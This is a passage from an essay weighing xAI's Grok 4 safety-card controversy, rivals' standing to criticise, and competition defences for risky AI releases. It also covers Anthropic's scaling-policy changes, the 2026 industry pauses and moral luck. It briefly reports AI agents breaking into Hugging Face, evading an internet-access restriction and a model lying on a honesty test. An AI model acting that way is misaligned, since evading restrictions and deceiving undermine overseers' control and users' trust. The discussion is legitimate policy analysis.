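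Barak had enough evidence for a presumptive verdict, because help with chemical weapons is a serious and foreseeable hazard and xAI had either skipped the tests or kept the results to itself. Marks's claim that xAI had made no assessment at all went beyond the available evidence. Hendrycks's reply was some evidence against that claim, though it did not answer the complaint about secrecy. xAI could reply promptly when it wanted to, as it did when users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company explained the cause, changed the model's instructions and published the details.

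xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, appeared six weeks after the release. It names the model's expert-level biology as the area of highest concern. On a test of practical virology, one version of Grok 4 answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly and another 71 per cent, while human experts managed 22 per cent. But with its safeguards on, the model answered at most 1 per cent of the harmful questions in xAI's own collection. On AgentHarm, a test of malicious tasks that a model carries out with software tools, the figure was 14 per cent. xAI concluded that the risk of malicious use was low. The card covers the versions on sale in August and doesn't date the tests, so it can't show what the company knew on 9 July.

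*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, disputes the card. It reports that Grok 4 was still describing how to make the nerve gas sarin after xAI published the card, and that it stopped about a week later. The post also criticizes xAI for not reporting any attempt by testers to break the safeguards that its claim of low risk depended on. The first version of the card named the UK's AI Security Institute as an outside tester. xAI removed the name within two days without announcing the change, but went on citing third-party tests. When the post was republished a week later, xAI had not replied. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a page in its model catalogue, Microsoft's evaluations found Grok 4 more likely to produce harmful content than other models it offered in the same way.

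| Charge in July 2025 | What emerged later | Does it stand? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. | It published one six weeks later. | Yes |
| xAI had not assessed the model's safety. | Hendrycks said that it had, and the card gives results without dates. | Nobody has shown it |
| The safeguards were inadequate. | An outside tester got instructions for sarin even after the card appeared. | Probably |

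xAI is badly placed to argue that safety reports for today's models are only for show, though if that were true, it would be a good defence against the charge that skipping one is negligent. By its own account, xAI added filters against biological and chemical weapons because the model was so capable in those fields, and it relied on its safeguards in calling the risk low. If those safeguards mattered in August, customers and the public already had reason to ask about them in July.

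xAI gave no public justification for the six-week gap, so "irresponsible" survives as a verdict on the release, on narrower grounds than Marks claimed. How much anyone at the company is to blame remains open, because outsiders still don't know who decided to launch without the card, or why.

The company's practice later changed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, states that the company evaluated the model's safety before release. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, declares compliance with the California act, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities under that framework. These documents don't justify the earlier release, but they are a reason to check whether the July verdict applies to later models before repeating it.

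Each new document also gives critics something to check. In August 2025 xAI said that it would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of its answers on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied in 71.9 per cent of its answers. xAI tried to justify the release by saying that the model was for programming and that few people would use it as a general assistant. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the rule had no exception for programming.

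### Critics who work for rivals

Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition." His hesitation was understandable, since xAI's customers might have gone to OpenAI. Some readers will think he had no right to criticize xAI, which is a claim about his standing to blame.

In "Casting the First Stone" (2006), G. A. Cohen described two ways to silence a critic without denying what she says. One is to reply that she has done the same thing, and the other is to reply that she helped bring it about. Barak's employer, OpenAI, could be met with the first reply. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it did not regard as a frontier model, and that Google had taken months to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites are objectionable because they claim a protection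 from blame that they deny to others. Marks avoided this hypocrisy by admitting that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too. Barak may also have objected to his own company's lapses, and an employee isn't to blame for everything his employer does wrong.

A critic's standing affects whether she may demand an apology, or even a reply, but not whether her claim is true. A developer should therefore check the claim even if the critic lacks standing. For example, Grok 4 had no system card in July 2025, regardless of who pointed it out.

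A critic's interests do matter when outsiders have to take her word for something. If Marks had claimed to have seen secret test results from xAI, readers would have had good reason to wait for confirmation from someone outside Anthropic. Rivals also choose which companies to criticize. People who heard about safety failures only from OpenAI's staff would learn a lot about xAI and little about OpenAI, even if everything they heard were true.

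A charge doesn't have to come from a rival either. Steven Adler, an independent researcher who once led safety teams at OpenAI, also criticized xAI's failure to publish its results, and said that governments and the public deserve to know how companies handle such risks. Duff argues in *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* that to be responsible is to be responsible to somebody. xAI made its Seoul commitments publicly, and its model could endanger people who had never used it, so it had to answer to many people besides its competitors. It could have given Nolan an explanation even if it thought that Barak and Marks had no right to one.

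### Accusations that outlive their answers

If a critic writes that a release was irresponsible unless the company can explain itself, her readers may remember only "irresponsible." Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert found evidence of this effect in 1994, when they gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet had contained oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many people still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

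This counts against careless verdicts, but defenders of the full-context view can't avoid the problem by telling critics to ask questions instead. Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) showed people newspaper headlines about political candidates and found that asking whether a candidate had links to something disreputable did nearly as much damage as asserting it. An article titled "Did xAI test Grok 4?" might have hurt the company about as much as Barak's post did.

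Critics can reduce the damage by stating which facts the verdict rests on and what would change it, so that readers know what to look for in the reply. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the false story when the correction also gave them another cause for the fire. The newspaper should therefore report that the water company was fighting a parasite as prominently as it reported the original charge, not just withdraw the word "irresponsible." Critics should also aim a presumptive verdict at the release or the company until they have evidence about a particular person. A large company can publish its answer to millions of people, but a junior engineer named in a headline may never shed the accusation.

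Some unfairness will remain, and how much to accept depends on how much harm waiting would do. If the clocks don't go back until the autumn, the reporter should give the insulin company longer to reply, because nobody will die from the delay. If they go back tonight, patients need the warning before they go to bed, and a company that turns out to have a good answer can recover from a day of bad headlines.

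## Whether competition justifies or excuses a risky release

Developers accused of irresponsibility often reply, "If we hadn't released it, someone less careful would have," though the insulin company didn't try this defense. The main views disagree more sharply about this claim than about any other fact. People who judge a release by the risk it imposes have to consider rivals, because what a rival would do affects how dangerous each of the developer's options is. People who judge developers by their role say a rival's carelessness doesn't cancel anyone's duty to test. For people who focus on quality of will, it matters whether the developer considered the rival when it decided or only afterwards.

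A firm that cites competition to defend a risky release can mean three different things. Suppose it sells a gadget that opens most electronic car locks, and both locksmiths and thieves buy it. The firm might say that the thieves would have bought the same gadget from a competitor, so the release made no difference. It might say that it checks its buyers' identity and the competitor doesn't, so the release made things better. Or it might say that it would have gone bankrupt without the gadget, so it had no real choice. The first two defences are justifications and the third is an excuse, and each needs its own evidence.

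### The replaceable scientist

In a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence that a person's wrongdoing makes no difference to the outcome. His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he refuses. Hired killers and death-camp guards could say the same, so if the argument excuses the scientist, it seems to excuse almost anyone. Yet people who judge acts by their consequences, as Glover does, find it hard to say what is wrong with the argument.

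Glover first considers acts that each make only a tiny difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry, but every bandit can say that nobody would notice what he took. Glover concludes that each is answerable for a hundredth of the harm. He calls this the principle of divisibility. In the same way, if twenty firms release programs that each make fraud slightly easier, and together the programs cost pensioners £100 million, each firm is answerable for about £5 million, even if nobody can trace a single theft to its program.

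The scientist's case is harder because the weapons will exist in full without him. Kagan (2011) discusses the wider group of cases in which many people's acts together cause harm, although no individual's act seems to matter. He argues that usually someone's act does make the difference, and since nobody knows whose, everyone has to consider the chance that it is theirs. Suppose a software company cuts a month of testing from its next product each time its competitors release ten new products. Only every tenth release has this effect, but a competitor that has lost count has a one in ten chance of making that release, so it should expect its release to reduce testing by a tenth of a month on average.

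Glover doesn't think it helps to give the scientist the common reply, "What if everyone did that?" Following David Lyons, he points out that a fair description of the act must include the fact that someone else would otherwise take the job. If every scientist took such a job only when an equally able colleague would otherwise take it, the same weapons would exist. Applying the test without considering what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions, such as a country disarming alone when its enemy won't.

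Glover has more hope for side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead, make such work less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover calls side effects that reinforce themselves spirals. A small party that loses votes looks less likely to win, and so loses more. A race to release AI models is an obvious spiral, because each launch leads rivals to hurry, which leads the first firm to hurry too. A firm that argues "someone else will" assumes its rivals' plans are fixed, and so overlooks its own effect on them.

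Glover admits that side effects won't always defeat the scientist's argument. If the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and can't find other work, taking the job may do no harm. But Glover contrasts him with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter a great deal. A leading AI company is like Russell, since its competitors study what it does.

A risky release may also be unfair to competitors. Suppose six firms agree to wait for a common safety test, and one breaks the agreement because it believes the other five will keep the public safe enough. Glover gives little weight to complaints of unfairness unless the free rider makes the others work harder, as when someone stops helping to push a car. The class notes *Making No Difference* (Pomona College, 2021) object that unfairness may be bad even if it burdens no one. The five firms would probably agree,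 but in a competitive market the sixth would also burden them by taking their customers.

### What the arms dealer was trying to do

Many people would refuse the scientist's job even if they were sure that refusing changed nothing. Glover connects this with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, which said that a brave person can at least refuse to take part in a lie, even if it enters the world without him. Glover worries that other people may suffer so that this person can avoid taking part in a wrong. In a story by Bernard Williams, a traveller comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if the traveller shoots one. Glover thinks the traveller should shoot. He would admire a man who couldn't bring himself to do it, but he warns against concluding from the man's character that refusing was right. An engineer who resigns from a dangerous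 project may likewise deserve admiration even if her replacement is worse.

Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, discusses an arms dealer who says that his competitors would have sold the same weapons. Gardner replies that the dealer has to answer for his own sales and his competitors for theirs. The dealer can't cancel out his sales by subtracting the competitors' sales he prevented. He may use the prevented sales to justify his own only if he sold weapons in order to prevent them, which is rarely why people sell weapons. Gardner still thinks that numbers matter, and that someone could be justified in torturing one person if this were the only way to stop kidnappers from torturing a hundred.

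The dealer's motive probably cannot settle whether the sales were wrong. If his presence in the market kept weapons from a massacre, the survivors have no reason to wish he had stayed out, even if he only wanted the money. His motive matters more to whether he deserves credit or blame. But Gardner's condition is a good test of whether to believe a company that says it entered a dangerous business to make it safer. A company with that aim would keep checking whether it was succeeding, while one that thought of the reason afterwards would have no need to.

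Some philosophers reply to the no-difference claim by appealing to joint action. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together, even if no individual's part makes a difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which no single aircrew had much effect on how many people died. The argument applies well to the staff of one company, so an engineer who worked on a harmful product can't clear herself by saying that the team would have finished it without her. It is much harder to apply to rival companies, because they share no plan and each would welcome the others' failure.

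Katz similarly doubts that consumers join in a company's wrongdoing by buying from it. He argues instead that a purchase can help cause a harm without making any difference to it. If two factories each pour enough waste into a river to kill all the fish, each contributes to the deaths, even though the fish would have died without its waste. In the same way, a firm whose program teaches a burglar to defeat an alarm contributes to the burglary, even though the burglar could have learned it from another program.

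A contribution of this kind is not by itself grounds for blame. The blog post *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, which summarizes a 2013 book by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, treats coercion and the choice of a lesser evil as separate questions from whether somebody contributed. Glover would not fault a developer whose release made no difference, counting all its side effects. A release by a company with influential competitors will seldom meet that condition. When it doesn't, the developer needs to show either that its presence improved matters or that it had an excuse.

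### Losing business and being threatened

Companies sometimes talk as if competition excused them the way a minister's threat to jail their staff would. The *Model Penal Code* excuses a person who commits a crime because of a threat of unlawful force that someone of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. A threat to her income is not enough, and the excuse fails if she recklessly put herself where such threats were likely. Contract law is a little more generous, since courts sometimes cancel a contract that one side signed under an illegitimate economic threat. But in *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long* (1979), an appeal from Hong Kong, the Privy Council held that commercial pressure alone is not duress.

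The law is reasonable here. A rival that launches first hasn't threatened anyone, and is only doing what companies in a market are supposed to do. The slower firm chose to enter that market, and it stands to lose mostly money, which its investors knew they might lose.

Commercial loss can sometimes excuse a risky release. Suppose a woman who makes carbon monoxide alarms has mortgaged her house to pay for a new model. A rival releases one first, and the bank will call in her loan on Friday unless she ships, so she skips the last test. If she reasonably puts the chance of a fault at one in a million, most people would blame her very little. But if she knows that one alarm in a hundred won't sound, the threat of losing her house doesn't come close to excusing her. In both cases she ought to run the test as soon as the loan is safe, and recall the alarms if they fail it.

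Large companies have a weaker claim than she does. A corporation can't lose its home, and if a big technology firm fails, its directors will soon find other jobs. Employees much further down often have the best excuse. If an engineer's right to stay in the country depends on her job, and she signs a release form after her manager threatens to dismiss her, she has acted under something much closer to duress. Her excuse doesn't extend to the manager or the company.

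A director may answer that the company's survival matters to everyone, because only careless firms will be left if it fails. That may be true, but the director is then offering a justification rather than an excuse, and has to show that the release made things better.

### Two points of risk

Sometimes a worse actor does step in. Around the turn of the century, the Canadian company Talisman owned part of an oil project in Sudan, and the government spent its share of the revenue on a civil war that had displaced millions of people. Under pressure from human rights campaigners, Talisman sold its stake to India's state-owned oil company, which the campaigners had much less power to embarrass. The war continued, and the government kept receiving oil revenue.

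But only one company could own Talisman's stake, whereas any number of companies can release AI models. A careful company that enters the market usually adds to the risk from the others instead of replacing it. Suppose a careless company is building a system with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company is considering building one too, which would add 2 percentage points to the risk.

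| What the careful firm does | Rival's risk | Its own risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| It joins, and the rival becomes more careful | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| It joins, and the rival hurries | 11% | 2% | 13% |

Adding the two risks is slightly inaccurate, because both systems might cause a disaster, but it is close enough for figures this small. Joining lowers the total risk only if it brings the rival's risk below 8 per cent. If the rival's risk falls to 7 per cent, the public is one point safer. If it rises to 11 per cent, the public is three points worse off, even though the firm has kept its promises and its own system is still much the safer of the two. Comparing the firm's 2 per cent with the rival's 10 per cent would settle the question only if the firm drove the rival out of business.

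The firm won't know in advance how the rival will react. If it assigns a probability *q* to the rival's risk falling to 7 per cent, and 1 − *q* to its rising to 11, the expected total is 9*q* + 13(1 − *q*), or 13 − 4*q*. This is below 10 only if *q* is above 0.75. On the prospective view, the firm therefore needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that it will lower the rival's risk.

Suppose two firms each believe that they are the careful one. Each estimates its own risk at 2 per cent, expects its presence to lower the other's from 10 per cent to 7, and joins expecting a total of 9. If each is in fact as careless as the other believes, each contributes 7 and the total is 14, compared with 10 for one firm alone. If both are as careful as they think they are, the total is 4, compared with 2 for one alone. The public is worse off either way. When two firms are alike, having both is safer than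 having one only if each more than halves its risk because the other is there.

Honest mistakes can add to the pressure to compete. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) describe the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several people can take a step on behalf of everyone, the person who most overestimates its value is likely to take it. Suppose joining the race would in fact be harmful, and each of five well-meaning firms has an independent 20 per cent chance of concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them joins is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. Once one firm has joined, the others can cite a real competitor as a reason to join too.

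### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in November 2025 why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to work at Anthropic on the character of its Claude models. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic could be the company responsible. As far as he can see, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the best available plan is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the safety problem in a hurry.

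Carlsmith concludes that the direct benefits of advanced AI, such as medical progress and economic growth, don't justify the risk of any company, including Anthropic, building superintelligence with current knowledge. He suspects that this holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today, since those people would probably also do better to wait a few years while researchers learned how to make it safe. The only justification he finds viable is that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that some justifications of this form are bad, such as wanting to be part of the action, which is close to Gardner's complaint about the arms dealer.

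Carlsmith therefore thinks that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to do what Anthropic is doing, but he doesn't infer that Anthropic should shut down on its own. One argument for shutting down treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Perhaps Anthropic should then follow the policy it would want everyone to follow. Carlsmith answers that some competitors appear determined to race regardless, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of any common policy.

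He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, mostly because of things that a leading developer can do and an outsider can't. It can study dangerous behaviour in the most capable models, publish what it finds, set an example to the industry and support regulation from a position of authority. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he admits that this exercise can mislead if it leaves out what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He says a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

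Carlsmith's position is consistent, and he is frank about how much of it rests on judgement. People who cite it usually overlook one implication. If only the prospect of other developers could justify the risk, Anthropic can't count the lives its models may save in favour of release when the argument about rivals looks weak.

### The "calculated bet"

Anthropic makes the argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values it wants its models to have. The company believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, but is building it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" and reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also acknowledges that a wiser and more coordinated civilization would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure,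 but says that it still takes full responsibility for its actions.

By taking full responsibility, Anthropic gives up the excuse that competition left it no choice. It claims to have chosen well in bad circumstances, so the public can ask it for evidence that the bet is working. The bet is also conditional on powerful AI coming regardless. Whether it is, and how soon, depends partly on how hard the leading companies, including Anthropic, push to develop it.

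Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, defended the company's approach in an interview recorded in July 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible and taking far more risk than it should. But he gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if it stays this reckless. He denies that the race is a coordination problem, because too many of the people in it want to race. If he is right, the other companies are not waiting for reassurance that a careful company could give them by leaving.

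80,000 Hours podcast host Rob Wiblin also asked Karnofsky when Anthropic should stop. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky answered that no particular level of capability would decide it. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell what the model wanted, he would ask what stopping would achieve. He said that announcing a stop might shock governments into regulating and other companies into stopping, or everyone might laugh and carry on.

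This question exposes a difficulty in the argument, which needs rivals to be determined enough to carry on if the careful company stays out, but open enough to influence to become safer if it joins. Both can be true, because a company that would never give up the race might still copy a safety measure that takes almost no time or money. It is less likely to copy one that would delay it by months. The more determined the rivals are, the less likely it is that the careful company's example will bring their share of the risk below 8 per cent.

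### Who gains from the argument

Critics find this reasoning suspiciously convenient because it implies that people who want to build an exciting and lucrative technology would be irresponsible not to. Anthropic says that Claude is central to its commercial success, which is central to its mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence. A critic could reply that any profitable release will then count as a contribution to safety. The company's reasoning also has few independent supporters. Anthropic's constitution credits Carlsmith with writing significant parts of the text and Karnofsky with significant contributions, so their agreement with the company is much weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

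Some readers of Carlsmith's essay asked why he would accept shares in Anthropic, which would lose value if he ever persuaded it to stop. He agreed the conflict of interest was real. He planned to take the shares for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security, and to reconsider later. Another employee answered that the value of the shares hardly affects his judgement, and that his friends at work and a secure, prestigious job probably bias him more. This is believable but not very reassuring, because the influence of friends is harder to remove than that of shares, which an employee can give away.

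The argument may still be sound. A doctor who earns more by operating may be right that the patient needs an operation. But the patient has good reason to get a second opinion from someone who isn't paid to operate, and the public has the same reason to want outsiders to check a company's claim that its presence makes a dangerous industry safer.

### Anthropic's rule on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

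The new rule follows from the argument about rivals. A company that is far ahead can stop for three months and still be in front. A company that is level with its competitors would fall behind by stopping, and if those competitors are less careful, total risk might rise. By that reasoning, the old promise could have required Anthropic to make the world more dangerous.

The rule works badly if every company adopts it. Only one company can be well ahead of all the others, so at most one would have to pause. In a close race, when companies are most likely to cut their tests short, none would have to. The rule also leaves Anthropic to judge what counts as a significant lead. Carlsmith had wished for more confidence that the company would stop when it should, and this revision must have made outsiders less confident.

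### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their work within six months of an article on the change in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, headlined "The end of voluntary pauses". In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It then suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that was preparing its latest models for release. According to its *Path to Astra*, it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

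OpenAI stopped a larger number of activities in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. Days later it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

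No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to do any of this, and they were competing with each other throughout, yet they were evidently able to stop for weeks. A company that says competition left it no time for a two-week test has to explain why it was so much less able to wait.

The pauses are much weaker evidence about stopping for a year. All of them were short or partial, and the companies kept selling the models they had already released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest training run, and GPT-6.2 less than eight weeks after it announced the September pause. The companies also stopped after embarrassing accidents, when continuing might have hurt them more with customers and regulators than waiting did. Both slowed down in the same summer, so neither learned what happens to a company that slows down alone.

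Karnofsky had wondered whether the world would listen if a leading company called for restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever other companies did. ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had just delayed a model.

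These replies count somewhat against the idea that everyone else would race regardless. At least one major competitor said it wanted to slow down too, and if it was sincere, "someone else will" was partly a self-fulfilling prediction the companies made about one another. But admitting an evaluator delays a company far less than slowing down does, and Amodei left the slowing down to coordination. Zuckerberg's reply also shows why a company might be afraid to go first.

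### Evidence about rivals

Whether a careful developer lowers the total risk depends on how its competitors respond, and outsiders can observe some of those responses. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months. This is some evidence that competitors follow a good example, though governments were asking for such documents at the same time. There is also evidence that a release can make competitors hurry. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, managers at Google declared a "code red", and Google announced a rival chatbot about ten weeks after the release.

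Better evidence would come from comparing how long each company tested its models before and after a careful competitor entered the market or delayed a launch. If rivals shorten their tests when the careful company releases something, and keep to their schedules when it waits, its presence probably adds to the danger. If they adopt its precautions, including some that slow them down, it may be reducing their share of the risk. The companies have the test records, and embedded evaluators could compare them without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

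The company's internal records can also help show whether it joined the race to make it safer. If it did, someone there should have estimated beforehand how competitors would react and written down what result would persuade the company to leave. The company should also have lobbied for rules that would bind everyone, itself included, because they would reduce the risk from the rivals it says it fears. If it competes only to keep worse companies out of the market, it should welcome even rules that would close the market entirely.

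## Whether the outcome of a release should change the verdict

A developer has to decide whether to release a product before anyone knows how it will turn out, but most people who judge the decision already know. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, sell programs that direct ambulances. On the same evidence, each skips its last week of tests because its sales staff are impatient. Each program has a 1 per cent chance of sending an ambulance to the wrong town in its first year. Alder's program does this, a man dies of a heart attack while he waits, and the firm's directors face an inquiry. Birch's program runs all year without a mistake, and its directors get a bonus.

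Birch's directors did everything that Alder's directors did. Anyone who blames Alder's directors more has to explain how an event they didn't control could make them more blameworthy.

### Nagel's driver and Williams's painter

Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in a 1976 paper, to which Thomas Nagel replied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the problem arises because people accept a principle they constantly break. The principle is that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. It explains why nobody blames a person who was pushed. But people blame a murderer more than a gunman whose target happened to trip as the bullet arrived, though neither gunman controlled whether the target tripped.

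Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, describes a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for neglecting the brakes. Nagel denies that such judgements are just passing emotion, because people can make them before they know the result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while racing upstairs, that he has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if it hasn't. Nagel thinks that both these judgements and the principle that people can be morally judged only for what they control will persist, and he sees no satisfactory solution to the conflict.

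Williams made the bolder claim that success can justify a choice. He imagined a version of the painter Paul Gauguin who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. If an accident on the voyage ended his career, nobody would learn whether he had been right to go. If he arrived and turned out to have no talent, he would have been wrong. If he painted masterpieces, he would have some justification, though Williams allowed that his family might still have a legitimate complaint.

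A director who releases a dangerous medical program in the hope of curing a disease might compare himself to this Gauguin. A cure would please many people, but those he endangered would still have the same complaint they could have made on the day of the release. Nagel himself says that some acts are so risky that no result can make them all right.

### Whether Alder is more to blame than Birch

Some philosophers hold that outcomes should not affect how we judge people. Adam Smith thought that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to a person's intentions, though he admitted that hardly anyone sticks to this in particular cases. On this view, Alder and Birch deserve the same reproach. That seems right about reproach, but it leaves out that Alder owes the dead man's family something Birch does not.

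A more plausible view is that outcomes change what people owe but not how much they are to blame. If two teenagers each take a neighbour's car without asking, and one skids on ice and dents it, only that one has to pay for a repair, but both showed the neighbour the same disrespect. This view fits Michael Zimmerman's distinction between how many things a person is responsible for and how blameworthy he is. Alder's directors are responsible for a death as well as a risk, but they are no more blameworthy than Birch's directors.

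The third view is that outcomes change blame itself. Hartman, in *Accepting Moral Luck*, argues that a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian is more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who doesn't. He also describes two corrupt judges who would both take a bribe, but only one gets an offer. Most people would put more blame on the judge who took the money, although the other was just lucky that nobody offered him a bribe. Elsewhere, Hartman argues that people who accept some kinds of moral luck can't reject the rest as unfair.

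A good reply to this doesn't mention fairness. The judge who received an offer had to make a decision, which expressed how little he cared about justice. The directors of Alder and Birch had all made their decisions before any ambulance set out, and the later death added nothing to what those decisions expressed about their attitudes. If blame depends on quality of will, luck in which decisions a person faces can affect it in a way that luck in later events can't.

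Nagel observes that in cases of negligence, people seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would make Birch's directors blameless, since any fault multiplied by zero harm is zero. But nobody thinks a drunk driver who gets home safely is blameless, and Nagel says only that others will reproach such a driver much less. Someone who thinks outcomes affect blame therefore needs a formula that leaves some blame for harmless recklessness, and must explain why it deserves less blame than recklessness that causes harm.

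The view that outcomes change only what is owed best fits the cases of Alder and Birch. It explains why Alder must face the family, and it gives Birch's directors no reason to think better of themselves because of a coincidence.

### Agent-regret

Williams also described what he called agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who hears about it regrets it, but the driver regrets it as something he did, and may want to make amends. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but Williams pointed out that they would think a little less of him if he accepted this too quickly.

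Agent-regret differs from remorse, which implies a belief that one has done wrong. Nagel agrees that the faultless lorry driver will feel terrible but need not reproach himself, so he doesn't count this as a case of moral bad luck. Engineers whose carefully tested dose calculator killed a patient are in the same position. They might reasonably want to meet the family and explain what happened. A company statement regretting "recent events" would be a poor substitute, because any stranger could have issued it.

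Susan Wolf suggested in "The Moral of Moral Luck" (2001) that a decent person accepts a special connection with the consequences of what she does, beyond anything outsiders could blame her for. This idea is useful for companies, whose lawyers often advise them not to express regret in case a court treats it as a confession. In England and Wales, the Compensation Act 2006 provides that an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, so a developer there can express agent-regret without conceding that the release was wrong.

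### A heart operation and a flood

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) ran five experiments on outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly. In the first, 20 undergraduates rated the thinking behind a series of medical decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. Success would relieve the pain and add five years to his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. Students rated the decision more highly if they read that the man had survived than if they read that he had died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. The participants who were asked whether outcomes should count generally said no. In 2023, a team led by Gilad Feldman repeated the first experiment with 692 Americans, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found that ratings for good and bad outcomes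 differed by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) studied hindsight bias, which is the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. They asked 76 students about a city that could pay for a bridge operator through the winter to guard against a flood. Some students took part in an imaginary hearing before any flood, and 24 per cent thought the city should take the precaution. Others took part in an imaginary trial after a flood, with matching evidence, and 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking it. The trial group also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been. A third group received instructions meant to counteract the bias, and judged about as harshly as the trial group.

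The same critic can have both biases. Someone who reads about Alder's ambulance may come to believe that the risk was 10 per cent rather than 1, which is a factual mistake caused by hindsight bias. Even a critic who has the risk right may show outcome bias, by thinking that taking a 1 per cent risk was worse because a man died.

### Blame follows harm more than wrongness does

Fiery Cushman (2008) found that outcomes influence judgements of blame more than judgements of wrongness. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether she did. People's judgements of how wrong her act was depended mainly on what she believed and wanted. Their judgements of how much blame or punishment she deserved also depended on whether she had burned her partner.

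Cushman also reported how people judge a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, believing that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. The rival is in fact allergic to hazelnuts. People blame the runner severely if the rival eats the salad and is fine, but less if the salad already contained hazelnuts and the rival dies from those. It is very hard to see how the hazelnuts could make the runner deserve less blame. Cushman suggests that people who learn of a harm look for whoever caused it, and that finding another cause distracts them from the would-be poisoner.

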